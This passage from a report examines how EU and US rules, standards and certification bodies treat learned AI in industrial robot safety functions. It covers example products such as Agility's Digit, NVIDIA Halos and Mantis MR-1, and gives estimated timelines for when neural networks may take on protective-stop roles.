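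In October, the editorial group had still not agreed on the draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On 5 November, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts, but none on AI. The complete guide, officially due by the end of 2026, will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide what "self-evolving" means.

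### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have placed a second set of requirements on some of these products. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

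The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to those in Section B, where the technical requirements have to come from the law for that sector.

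The Commission must therefore add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or Council can object within two months, and either can extend this period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028.

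The new rules will cover only systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act, so their scope also depends on the dispute about frozen networks. On the narrow reading, a robot manufacturer's own built-in detector needs no third-party assessment, so it would not be high-risk and the requirements planned for 2028 would not apply to it.

Supporters of the change want to avoid double assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of its AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The trade union federation industriAll Europe replied during the negotiations that the AI Act already let companies combine the two assessments. Recital 37 of the new regulation describes the same mechanisms for doing so, which weakens the argument about duplication. Putting all the requirements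 for a machine in one law may still make them easier to follow, especially for small companies.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that workers lose protection in the meantime. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, it gives the example of a forklift whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC argues that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the AI Act's safeguards, and that standards cannot create a protection missing from the law.

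The gap is smaller than the objection suggests, at least on paper. The AI Act's high-risk requirements for products of this kind were not due to apply until 2 August 2027, and the same 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that stay in Section A. If the Commission is on time, the requirements for machinery will apply no later than those for Section A products, though up to a year later than originally planned.

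From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to create a traceability log, which Osborne Clarke lists alongside the compulsory assessment and which must remain available for at least five years. But the regulation has no detailed counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data or quality management, and the ETUC is right that the protection in 2028 depends on texts nobody has yet seen.

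It also raises the concern that legislators will narrow the definition of a safety component. The 2026 regulation changed that definition in the AI Act. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under Recital 7, the provider determines the purpose, and systems used only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not perform a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore describe an emergency brake as driver assistance, but the definition itself would probably still cover the brake because its failure would endanger people.

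### The missing AI standards

Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards counts as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI.

However, those standards are also late. Recital 40 says the high-risk requirements were postponed because standards and guidance were delayed and national authorities were slow to be appointed. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation either.

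Existing machine standards can fill only part of the gap. The minutes of the Commission's April meeting describe a review of around 670 standards that are to carry over from the old directive. Where a standard does not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety, the Commission will add a restriction when it lists the standard. A manufacturer can still use that standard for brakes and wiring, but not as evidence that a network is safe. For cybersecurity, the other large new subject, the standards bodies had a draft that they planned to publish in October 2026, but the minutes give no such date for AI.

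### The United States

US law does not require anyone to approve a learned safety function before a company sells it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not machine builders, and has no standard specific to industrial robots. Employers must follow its general rules on machine guarding and keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

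The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but after an accident OSHA can use it as evidence that a hazard was recognised and could practically have been reduced. Customers and insurers may also require compliance by contract. An employer that lets a network decide when a robot stops would therefore have to defend that choice after an accident, rather than the manufacturer having to justify it in advance.

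Testing companies offer voluntary certification for AI in products, such as UL 3115 from UL Solutions. A certificate may help a manufacturer convince buyers, but it does not relieve the employer of its duty. A US company that exports robots to the EU must also meet the Machinery Regulation there.

### One person-detector on its way to market

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system for a robotic bin-picking cell in the EU in March 2027. A neural network whose weights are fixed after training detects workers near the cell, and conventional logic stops the robot arm when someone comes too close. The stop function must reach Performance Level d (PL d).

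1. The company establishes that its product is a safety component, since customers will buy it separately to protect people.
2. It looks for the product in Annex I. On the broad reading the detector is in Part A and on the narrow one in Part B, but without a harmonised standard for AI, it needs a notified body either way.
3. It assesses the risks, including those of software updates it already plans, and compiles the technical file.
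4. The notified body examines the design and the evidence for its safety.
5. If the notified body issues a certificate, the company declares conformity and attaches the CE marking.
6. An integrator builds the detector into the cell. The integrator has to assess the whole cell, but the cell doesn't need another third-party assessment just because it contains the detector.

The examination in step 4 is where an agreed test is missing. For most of the product, the notified body can use established methods:

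| What the company has to show | Established method |
|---|---|
| A failed component does not go unnoticed or disable the stop | Architecture and self-tests under ISO 13849-1 |
| Random hardware failures are rare enough | PFHD calculation |
| The conventional logic does what its specification requires | Reviews, software rules and tests |
| The arm stops before a person reaches it, once the system has detected them | Separation formula and measured braking |
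| The network detects the people who will work there | None agreed |

For the last item, someone would have to decide how many people the test must include and which clothing, postures and lighting it must cover. They would also have to decide how often the network may miss a person in a PL d function, and whether a miss lasting ten video frames counts once or ten times. The PFHD estimate for the camera-based SARA shield, for example, is based on a single test person. DGUV Forum (2025), the German accident insurers' journal, concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, partly because tiny changes in conditions can greatly alter a system's decisions.

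The law still allows certification in this situation. A notified body may accept a method the company developed itself, provided the technical file shows that the product meets the legal requirements. But no standard specifies how many workers must be recorded, so one notified body might accept recordings of 50 while another asks for 5,000.

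## What are learned controllers trusted with in factories today?

Factories mostly trust learned software with the robot's work but rely on conventional devices to protect people, because there is no agreed test for a network that detects people. A few cameras with learned detection have safety certificates, but their certified safety levels are lower than a robot's protective stop normally requires, and most of them are used on machines other than robots.

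### Doing the work

Vision guidance, a typical task for learned software, means finding the part in a camera image and correcting the arm's path. *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller* (Wessling, 2026) lists screwdriving, machine tending, rack loading and depalletising among the uses of one such product. If the software is wrong, the screwdriver misses the bolt. The arm's protective stop and its limits on speed and force are separate safety functions that do not use the image.

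Mobile robots follow the same pattern. ABB fits its mobile robots with safety laser scanners to protect people. The scanners measure distance directly, so they still stop a robot in front of a person even if a navigation error sends it down the wrong aisle.

Humanoids depend more heavily on learning. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, Agility Robotics trains whole-body control models for its humanoid, Digit, in simulation and then runs them in warehouses and factories. At a South Carolina plant owned by the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Digit carries 11-kilogram baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor, taking about a minute per trip. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that this Digit cannot detect people, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier. The article also cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that only about 200 humanoids were working in factories at the time.

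In Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company recounts how it arrived at its present safeguards. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when it lost contact with it. The next version carried a safety controller on board, which steps in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. (Engineers call this a category 1 stop, which has nothing to do with the category 1 architecture in ISO 13849-1.)

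Agility decided that this was still not enough, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The barriers also have to protect people if the robot falls. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility representative describes them as about waist high. Digit is 1.75 metres tall and could topple over a barrier of that height, so an integrator would have to set the barrier back from the robot's route.

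Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people, which it calls cooperative safety. The robot must then recognise people by itself, so its detection software moves into the informing role, in which it supplies information to a safety function. Agility's representative told McKinsey that this was a hard problem but that "we have solved it". *Built for the Real World* says only that Agility is aiming to get beyond the barrier. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gives early 2027 as the target for sales. Agility says it will measure how well its AI detects people and monitor robots in use for declining performance, but it gives no figure for how often the network misses someone.

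### An envelope around a learned motion planner

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi studied a harder case, in which the learned software itself has to steer the robot around a worker. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated arm that moves a cube to a target while a person enters the workspace in various ways. The function that plans the arm's path was trained by reinforcement learning, which the institute says allows no guarantee about the output. It also says that AI functions cannot currently provide the reliability guarantees that safe operation needs.

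The engineers started from a list of generic AI risk factors and worked out how each could affect this system. To reduce the risks that mattered, they chose measures that protect, monitor or check the learned function while the robot is running. The institute calls the combined measures an AI Safety Envelope. The design follows the architectural options in TR 5469.

Each measure increased the share of 10,000 simulated scenarios that ended safely, and combining them all increased it further. This suggests that the measures catch different errors. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely on its own, but Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

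The institute does not report the safety rates. Even if none of the 10,000 scenarios had an unsafe outcome, the test would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 (at 95 percent confidence), which is far short of a performance level. If a worker entered the workspace six times an hour, that rate would allow one unsafe outcome about every 560 hours. The SARA shield gives a stronger guarantee for a similar task. Hitachi describes the project as a basis for future use, so for now the design has been tested but not installed.

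### Certified cameras and sensors

At least two products with AI-based detection have certificates that state a safety level. One is a camera from the Czech company Invanta that stops an industrial machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta says the camera meets SIL 1 and is the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified.

The second is HAND GUARD, which uses cameras and AI to detect hands near the blade of a sliding table saw. No standard for such systems existed, so the manufacturer, the Altendorf Group, commissioned a type examination from a trade association. According to the trade magazine Furniture Production, the examiners required the system to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, detect hands reliably enough, and meet PL c, which was already the requirement for these saws. EU law allows a company and an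 examiner to agree on a test for each individual case, and the Altendorf examination shows that they can do so at least for one machine with one well-defined hazard.

Other AI cameras warn of people near vehicles and outdoor machines. LUIS, a German camera maker, had one certified for construction machines in March 2025. *Machine Safety Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* (Vollmuth) describes another from the sensor maker SICK.

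Two recent sensors for robots reach PL d. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on one that locates objects by ultrasound. The other, the SR-1 from the American start-up Sensory Robotics (2026), builds a three-dimensional safety zone around an existing arm by timing reflected light. The arm slows as a person approaches and stops if they come too close. *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the SR-1's performance level and explains its appeal to factories, where restarting a conventional cell after someone has entered can take up to ten minutes.

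| Product | Protects people from | Learned detection? | Certified to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invanta camera | Industrial machines | Yes | SIL 1 |
| Altendorf HAND GUARD | Table saws | Yes | PL c |
| LUIS EDGE AI | Construction machines | Yes | German test principles for construction machines |
| Sonair ADAR | Robots | Unclear | SIL 2 and PL d |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Robot arms | Unclear | PL d |

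SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, but a robot's protective stop requires PL d by default. An integrator could therefore use Invanta's camera for that stop only if the risk assessment justified a lower level. The two PL d products may well work without a trained network, because measuring distance with ultrasound or reflected light doesn't require one.

### What did Mantis certify?

The MR-1 arm from the American company Mantis Robotics looks like a counterexample, because the company markets it as "physical AI" and sells it for use without a fence. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) reports that the testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm carries 5 kilograms and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Mantis says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at PL d, and that built-in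 sensors measure the distance to nearby objects and adjust its speed.

*Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* (Leonida, 2026) says that the arm uses AI to perceive its surroundings in three dimensions. Neither article says that the certified functions are learned.

*Robot System* (2023), a patent application by Mantis, describes a design that needs no learning. Proximity sensors cover the moving parts of the arm, and sensors in the joints measure its speed. A safety module compares these readings with fixed limits. It slows the arm when an object comes within a set distance, and stops it if the object comes within a second, shorter distance or the arm exceeds its speed limit. A separate module issues commands for ordinary motion. It also contains software that recognises hand gestures, so that a person can guide the arm.

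This evidence suggests that the robot uses AI but has a conventional safety function. The Robot Report's *Mantis Robotics launches dual-arm, fenceless robot* (2026), in which Mantis calls its safety platform a "reflex system", is consistent with this. But the product may differ from the patent application, and only the documents behind the certificate could confirm how the safety function works. If this is right, the safety module would still enforce its limits on speed and distance when learned software sent a bad command.

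An arm like this can reach its top speed and can work close to people, but not at the same time. Suppose it reacts within 0.05 seconds and brakes at 100 m/s², which is very hard braking. From 10 metres per second, braking takes 0.1 seconds and half a metre, and the usual separation formula requires about 1.24 metres to a walking person, before any margin. At 1 metre per second, about 15 centimetres would be enough. The certificate covers only the robot, so the integrator still has to assess the whole application.

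### Cameras that can switch off a scanner

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June, a package of hardware, software and inspection for companies that build safety systems for robots. Agility is the first to use it and plans to run person detection for its Digit robot on the hardware. NVIDIA rates an isolated section of the processor as capable of SIL 3, but that rating does not measure how often a network running on the processor will miss a person.

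The package includes an example application that uses cameras mounted around the workplace. NVIDIA describes how it works:

1. A network locates people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks them.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions, such as dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines reports from several cameras and discards those that are late or not confident enough.
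4. Fixed rules, running in the isolated section, tell the robot to stop or change speed, or temporarily mute its onboard safety system.

Muting means that the conventional protection stops responding. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the onboard protection so the forklift can work at full efficiency. The system restores the protection when a worker steps into the area or the monitor reports a problem with the images.

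This makes missing a person much more serious than in a system that can only add stops. Suppose workers follow the forklift into the trailer 1,000 times a year, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. Once in ten years, a worker would meet a forklift whose onboard protection is off. If the cameras could only add stops, the onboard protection would stay on. If it failed independently one time in 1,000 when needed, both would fail on the same entry once in 10,000 years.

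The monitor helps when a lamp fails or steam obscures a lens. It may not help when the network confidently overlooks someone in an ordinary image. The detector in the camera-based SARA shield almost always missed this kind of error. The confidence threshold in step 3 also needs care, because it reduces false alarms but can filter out a doubtful sighting of a worker, which is a good reason to switch the forklift's protection back on. Developers can change these rules.

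So far, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer application as a safety concept, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* still describes it that way. At launch, the software was available only in early access. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether customers have integrated its products correctly, but an outside body has to issue the final certificate.

### A network that makes the decision itself

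In the products whose workings are public, fixed rules determine what to do with the information. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an industrial robot using a certified network to determine this instead.

The evidence for this negative finding is limited. Announcements often omit which software a certificate covers, and a company could install a learned safety function in its own plant without publicising it. The same uncertainty applies to learned person detection at PL d, since a sensor maker doesn't have to disclose that its product contains a neural network.

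Companies can apply for certification of AI safety functions. The certification body of the Danish Technological Institute (DTI) offers to examine them, and DTI says it is one of the few organisations in Europe approved to do so. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, published by DTI, gives the example of a camera that detects people around robots. This offer does not show that any such product has passed. In a white paper on person detection, Fraunhofer IKS writes that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. The Invanta and Altendorf certificates show that this is too sweeping for machines in general, but it still describes robot cells fairly well.

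### Should AI have a safety role at all?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman welcomes AI for navigation but argues that the system that stops a robot should be independent of it and follow rules that people can verify. His main reason is that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation. An error comparable to a chatbot inventing an answer can injure someone when it happens in a 3,000-pound vehicle.

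However, one of Bearman's own examples shows the limits of predictable rules. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for the robot's cargo. Bearman uses the case to argue for a risk assessment at every site, which would be just as necessary with AI.

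NVIDIA takes the opposite view, that traditional safety systems no longer work once robots leave their cages and that AI has to take over. It sells the hardware for this, but part of its argument has independent support. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that detects people with cameras and AI, and says the prototype surpasses light barriers. A light barrier registers only that something has crossed a line. It cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet or detect whether someone who crossed earlier is still inside. Frequent needless stops also tempt staff to bypass a safeguard.

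If learned perception can only add stops to a working conventional safeguard, Bearman's objection is much weaker. A person the network misses is as well protected as before, provided that workers do not become careless because they trust the cameras. But companies mainly want to remove the fence or the scanner's needless stops, which this arrangement does not allow. To do that, they must let the network replace or mute the older device, and the network's miss rate then directly affects safety.

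Bearman's "never" is hardest to defend for the table saw. The wood would trigger a light curtain in front of the blade, and the operator's hands have to work close to the blade, so a fixed zone can't protect them. A camera that recognises hands can. Most robot cells, however, have a conventional alternative, and a network that replaces it should have to protect people at least as well.

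## How long until learned controllers take over safety roles, and what sets the pace?

Learned controllers already perform tasks in some robot cells, and a few certified cameras use learned detection at safety levels below PL d, the level a robot's protective stop normally requires. The next step is a network that supplies information to a PL d stop or performs the stop itself. Neither the standards committees nor the certification bodies appear to have published a forecast of when this will happen in industrial robots. The few published dates come from a humanoid manufacturer, the press and aviation.

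### Forecasts, and who makes them

The most specific forecasts concern Agility's humanoid, Digit, and the informing role. In March 2025, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, expected humanoids and people to work side by side that year, according to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* By November, OODA Loop reported that the company was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. In a March 2026 press release, Agility promised the first "cooperatively safe" humanoid in 2026. Rocking Robots' *Humanoids beyond the hype* gives the end of 2026 for North America, with Europe to follow, and says that people and robots may share an area but not work on the same task at the same time.

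Agility unveiled this robot, Digit 5, in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says it uses AI and new sensors to recognise when people are near, and then stops or sits down if necessary. The company has a strong interest in an early date. It was about to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion, after a year of $1.8 million in revenue and a $140 million operating loss. It had about $300 million in orders, and its chief business officer said nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

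Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, but says the safety standards are far from ready. He also cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the infrastructure for learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it would profit from work to close that gap.

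Forecasts for standards are just as weakly supported. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) puts the safety standard for humanoids three to four years from ratification, but it comes from New Market Pitch, a market blog and a weak source for such a date. China's industry ministry has proposed formulating at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The target is a draft and also counts standards on subjects such as terminology, interfaces and identification codes.

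Forecasts of robot sales are easier to find, but they don't measure how soon learned controllers will take over safety roles. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) expects collaborative robots to grow from just under 10 percent of industrial robot shipments in 2025 to 16 percent by 2030. All of those robots could run learned task software and still rely on conventional scanners to protect people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Artificial Intelligence in Robotics* says AI is entering robotics much more slowly, and in a far narrower field, than people commonly assume. The federation represents the robot industry, so it has little reason to understate progress.

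### Delays that better AI could shorten

Much of certification work is finding hazards, planning tests, running them and documenting the results. The robot maker ABB and the Norwegian research institute Simula want to automate a large part of this in a project called ConCerT. Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots* describes a system that tests robots continually during development, using simulations in the cloud and physical tests in which engineers deliberately cause faults. The goal is to cut the time to certify one safety module from about 11 days of manual work to one or two.

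This would help most with updates. A manufacturer that changes a module every month now needs about 132 days of work a year to recertify it, and would need 12 to 24 days if the project succeeds. *ARC-2* (2026) also proposes continuous compliance, based on managing changes to a system. But ConCerT starts with painting robots, which usually work in closed booths, so it postpones the hardest question, whether a network detects people.

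Generative AI can also draft the documents. Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots* offers tools that help engineers identify hazards, derive requirements, plan tests and assemble the safety case, the structured argument that an assessor reads. The institute still considers human expertise indispensable. The possible savings are also limited, because safety compliance accounts for up to 20 percent of the engineering costs of a robot application, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center*.

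*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) explains why such tools don't remove the need for human assessors. An AI-written failure analysis can contain plausible but false entries, so experts have to review it before an audit. Authorities also have to accept this kind of evidence, and someone has to validate the tool to a level of confidence that matches the hazard. If AI lets manufacturers submit ten times as many safety cases, the same few assessors will have to read them all, and the queue may get longer.

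A company can also need years of engineering to certify a product that works. Veo Robotics began selling FreeMove, its safety system for robots, in 2019, but customers wanted a certified version. Its chief executive recalls in Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* that producing one took a team of 35 engineers another two years. If all of them worked on it full time, that is 70 person-years. AI could probably do a good part of this work today, including proofs about the code.

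### Delays that better AI could not shorten

Better training can make a network miss fewer people and so make it more likely to pass a safety test, but it doesn't shorten the test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours requires three million hours without a failure.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would only show a dangerous failure rate below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is PL a. The robots also worked behind barriers, so the hours provide little evidence of how well they would detect people beside them. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reports a target of 20 hours a day for the new version. At that rate, 150 robots working 300 days a year would need three years and four months to reach three million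 hours, provided Agility did not retrain the detection network in that time.

Standards are slow for different reasons. *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (Control Design, 2025) reports that the latest revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011. A committee member writes in ELE Times that more than 50 people attended some meetings, so the group had to limit how many each country could send. The committee spent part of that time merging separate documents on collaborative applications, grippers and manual loading. AI can draft text and check it for contradictions, but it can't make competing manufacturers, insurers and labour inspectors agree on how often a network may fail to detect a hand. If work on the next revision began in 2026 and took as long as the last, the new standard would appear around 2034.

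The EU's new machinery rules apply from January 2027, and its AI requirements for machines are due by August 2028. Meeting these dates will not be enough to bring learned controllers into safety roles, because the Machinery Regulation does not describe how to certify a self-evolving system (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Some delays come from missing hardware. Ding and colleagues' humanoid lacks a safety-rated computer to run its balancing software, and someone has to design, build and qualify one. An arm with a single camera channel likewise needs a second channel or a proven self-test. Better sensors and a better safety controller would gain almost nothing in the Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use, because together these parts fail dangerously about 6 times in a billion hours, which is less than 1 percent of what PL d allows.

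Skilled assessors are also scarce. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that its staff may fall behind industry experts because they do not develop AI themselves. The agency plans training and joint projects with manufacturers. Bodies that test machines face the same problem and are mostly much smaller.

Liability makes buyers cautious even when a product is available. An employer who replaces a light curtain with a neural network may have to defend that choice after an accident, so waiting for others to adopt the technology first is reasonable.

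Factories keep machines for a long time, and an owner has little reason to replace a safeguard that works. If robot cells last 15 years and every new cell from 2035 onward has a learned safeguard, only a third of all cells would have one by 2040.

### How programmable controllers replaced safety relays

Factories have been through a similar change before. The programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, began to replace cabinets of hard-wired relays around 1970, but engineers kept it out of safety functions for decades. Control Design's *Machine Safety Update* gives two reasons. Electronic parts fail in ways that are hard to anticipate without sophisticated self-monitoring, and the usual tools gave too little control over who could change the safety program.

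NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, required relay logic until a new edition in 2002 permitted programmable safety systems. A year later, an engineer at DaimlerChrysler said in Control Design's *NFPA 79* that few American machine builders were using them, because conforming to the standard required close attention to detail. In January 2010, *Programmable Safety Controllers Are Slow to Gain Acceptance* (Montague, 2010) described how suppliers had taken years to release suitable products and users were taking even longer to adopt them. The standard therefore took about thirty years to permit the technology, which took at least eight more to become an ordinary choice.

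A product manager at the controller maker Rockwell Automation told Montague that people are especially hesitant to change anything that concerns safety. They changed their minds because a certificate from an organisation such as TÜV meant buyers did not have to judge the technology themselves, and because the new controllers saved time, for example by showing which gate was open when a machine stopped.

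The comparison with PLCs is too optimistic in one important respect, because the methods used to make PLCs safe don't catch a network that fails to detect a glove. The main worry about PLCs was random hardware failure, which engineers solved with two channels and self-tests. The safety program itself was short, and a reviewer could compare it with a written specification.

In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Standards committees had to learn how to assess safety software when safety PLCs arrived, and they now have decades of experience with it. The benefit is also larger this time, because a reliable person-detector could make the fence unnecessary, whereas a safety PLC did the same job as the relays with less wiring. Buyers may therefore need much less than eight years to adopt learned controllers once a standard exists.

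### How aviation stages the approval of machine learning

Aviation is the one field where a safety regulator, EASA, has published dates for increasingly demanding uses of AI. At EASA's Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at Level 3 it acts by itself. A person can still override it at Level 3A, but not at Level 3B.

The dates in the 2023 roadmap are predictions based on what the aviation industry expects, and EASA says they are not formal targets. datascience.aero's *Certification of AI systems by 2025* reports the dates in EASA's first roadmap, published in 2020, so readers can compare them with the 2023 dates to see how the forecasts changed.

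| Step | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First approval of AI that assists the crew | 2025 | 2025 |
| AI that works in a team with people | 2025 to 2030 | First approvals around 2035 |
| Autonomous commercial flight | 2035 | Probably after 2050 |

Over three years, the date for the most demanding step moved back by at least fifteen years, while the date for the nearest step did not change. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the framework for a Level 1 certification in 2025 was in place (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). It is unclear whether an approval followed in 2025.

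EASA writes its guidance years before it expects to need it. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, it published the version that covers Level 2 in March 2024, about a decade before the first expected approvals. A proposed next version adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and EASA expects to issue final Level 3 guidance in 2028, according to the roadmap. Robot makers have no equivalent plan showing which evidence an assessor will want at each stage.

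However, the aviation stages do not transfer directly to a robot cell. At Level 1, a pilot can reject a bad suggestion, but a worker cannot overrule a protective stop that fails to trigger, because the arm can reach them within a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent is a network that can only add stops to those triggered by a working scanner. A robot arm, unlike an aircraft, can normally stop safely. This should make approval easier and is a good reason not to apply the 2035 and 2050 dates to robots. Approval may be harder in other ways, because aviation has a central regulator and comparatively few types of aircraft, while machine safety has many test bodies and almost every cell is different.

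EASA also observed that some applicants were moving from machine learning to rule-based AI because of high safety requirements. The same could happen in factories. If ultrasonic and light-based sensors that need no training become good enough at PL d, many buyers will have no reason to wait for a learned detector.

### Arguments for a shorter wait

The first certificate for a robot cell doesn't have to wait for a standard, because the law already allows an examiner and a manufacturer to agree on a test for a single product, as happened with the Altendorf saw. To prepare for certification by an outside body, Agility will have Digit's safety software and AI components checked against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 in NVIDIA's inspection lab. ABI Research's *What Does the Latest ISO 10218 Safety Update Mean for Robot Manufacturers?* predicts that closer agreement between international and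 national standards will also speed up deployment, since one certified design can then be sold in many regions.

Field evidence could also accumulate quickly if many factories used the same detector. A network can run beside a conventional scanner for years without controlling anything, while the manufacturer compares what the two detect. If 3,000 cells each ran 8,000 hours a year, they would accumulate three million hours in about six weeks. The trial would put nobody at greater risk, and the scanner would provide part of the independent record needed to identify people the network missed. Keeping the network frozen for six weeks is also much more realistic than keeping it frozen for three years.

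Simulation can add situations that rarely occur in those six weeks, such as a worker falling into the cell. It helps developers find errors before anyone is hurt, but it can't show whether the simulator leaves out something important.

### Arguments for a longer wait

The hours from 3,000 cells support a claim only about similar cells. If most of them are in bright car plants, they provide little evidence about a foundry with steam and heavy protective clothing. They may also provide little evidence about rare events, because a fleet can log millions of hours with almost nobody lunging toward an arm. Koetsier similarly argues that a polished demo shows what a robot does under ideal conditions, while its safety depends on what it does in rare and ambiguous situations.

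A single serious accident could delay deployment more than any of this, and it could happen even if the product met its target. At one dangerous failure per million hours, 10,000 cells running 8,000 hours a year would have 80 dangerous failures annually. If a person were in the way in one of every hundred failures, someone would be hit roughly every 15 months. Conventional safeguards at the weak end of PL d are allowed the same failure rate. But after an accident caused by a relay, an investigator can usually find the welded contact, and the manufacturer can replace that part everywhere. With a network, the manufacturer may be unable to explain the error or show that retraining has removed it, so other users might switch the system off in the meantime.

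Past delays support the same conclusion. EASA's dates for the harder steps moved back, and so did Agility's first date for its robots to work beside people. Both forecasts came largely from companies that wanted the technology to succeed.

### An estimate for each role

The following dates are inferred from this evidence, not taken from a published forecast. "First use" means the first publicly documented case in an industrial robot cell. For the second and third roles, that case must also be at PL d. "Ordinary choice" means an integrator could choose the technology for a new cell without having to justify it as an exception.

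| Role of the learned software | First use | Ordinary choice for new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Task role: does the work under a conventional safeguard | Already in use | Now for some vision tasks, 2028 to 2032 for more general skills |
| Informing role: detects people for a stop with fixed rules | 2027 to 2030 | 2033 to 2040 |
| Safety role: decides on the stop or carries it out | 2032 to 2040 | After 2040, and perhaps never for fixed arms |

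The order in which learned controllers will take on different roles is much more certain than the dates. In the task role, the pace of adoption depends on performance and cost, because the conventional safeguard already provides the evidence of safety.

The early date for the informing role is based on a notified body or another certifier accepting a method developed for one product, and on certification taking two to three years, about as long as it took Veo. The later range is based on a harmonised standard with an agreed test for person detection appearing between 2031 and 2036, and on products and buyers needing another two to four years. An agreed test by 2029 would move the range up to the early 2030s. A serious accident in the first few years would probably push it toward 2040 or beyond.

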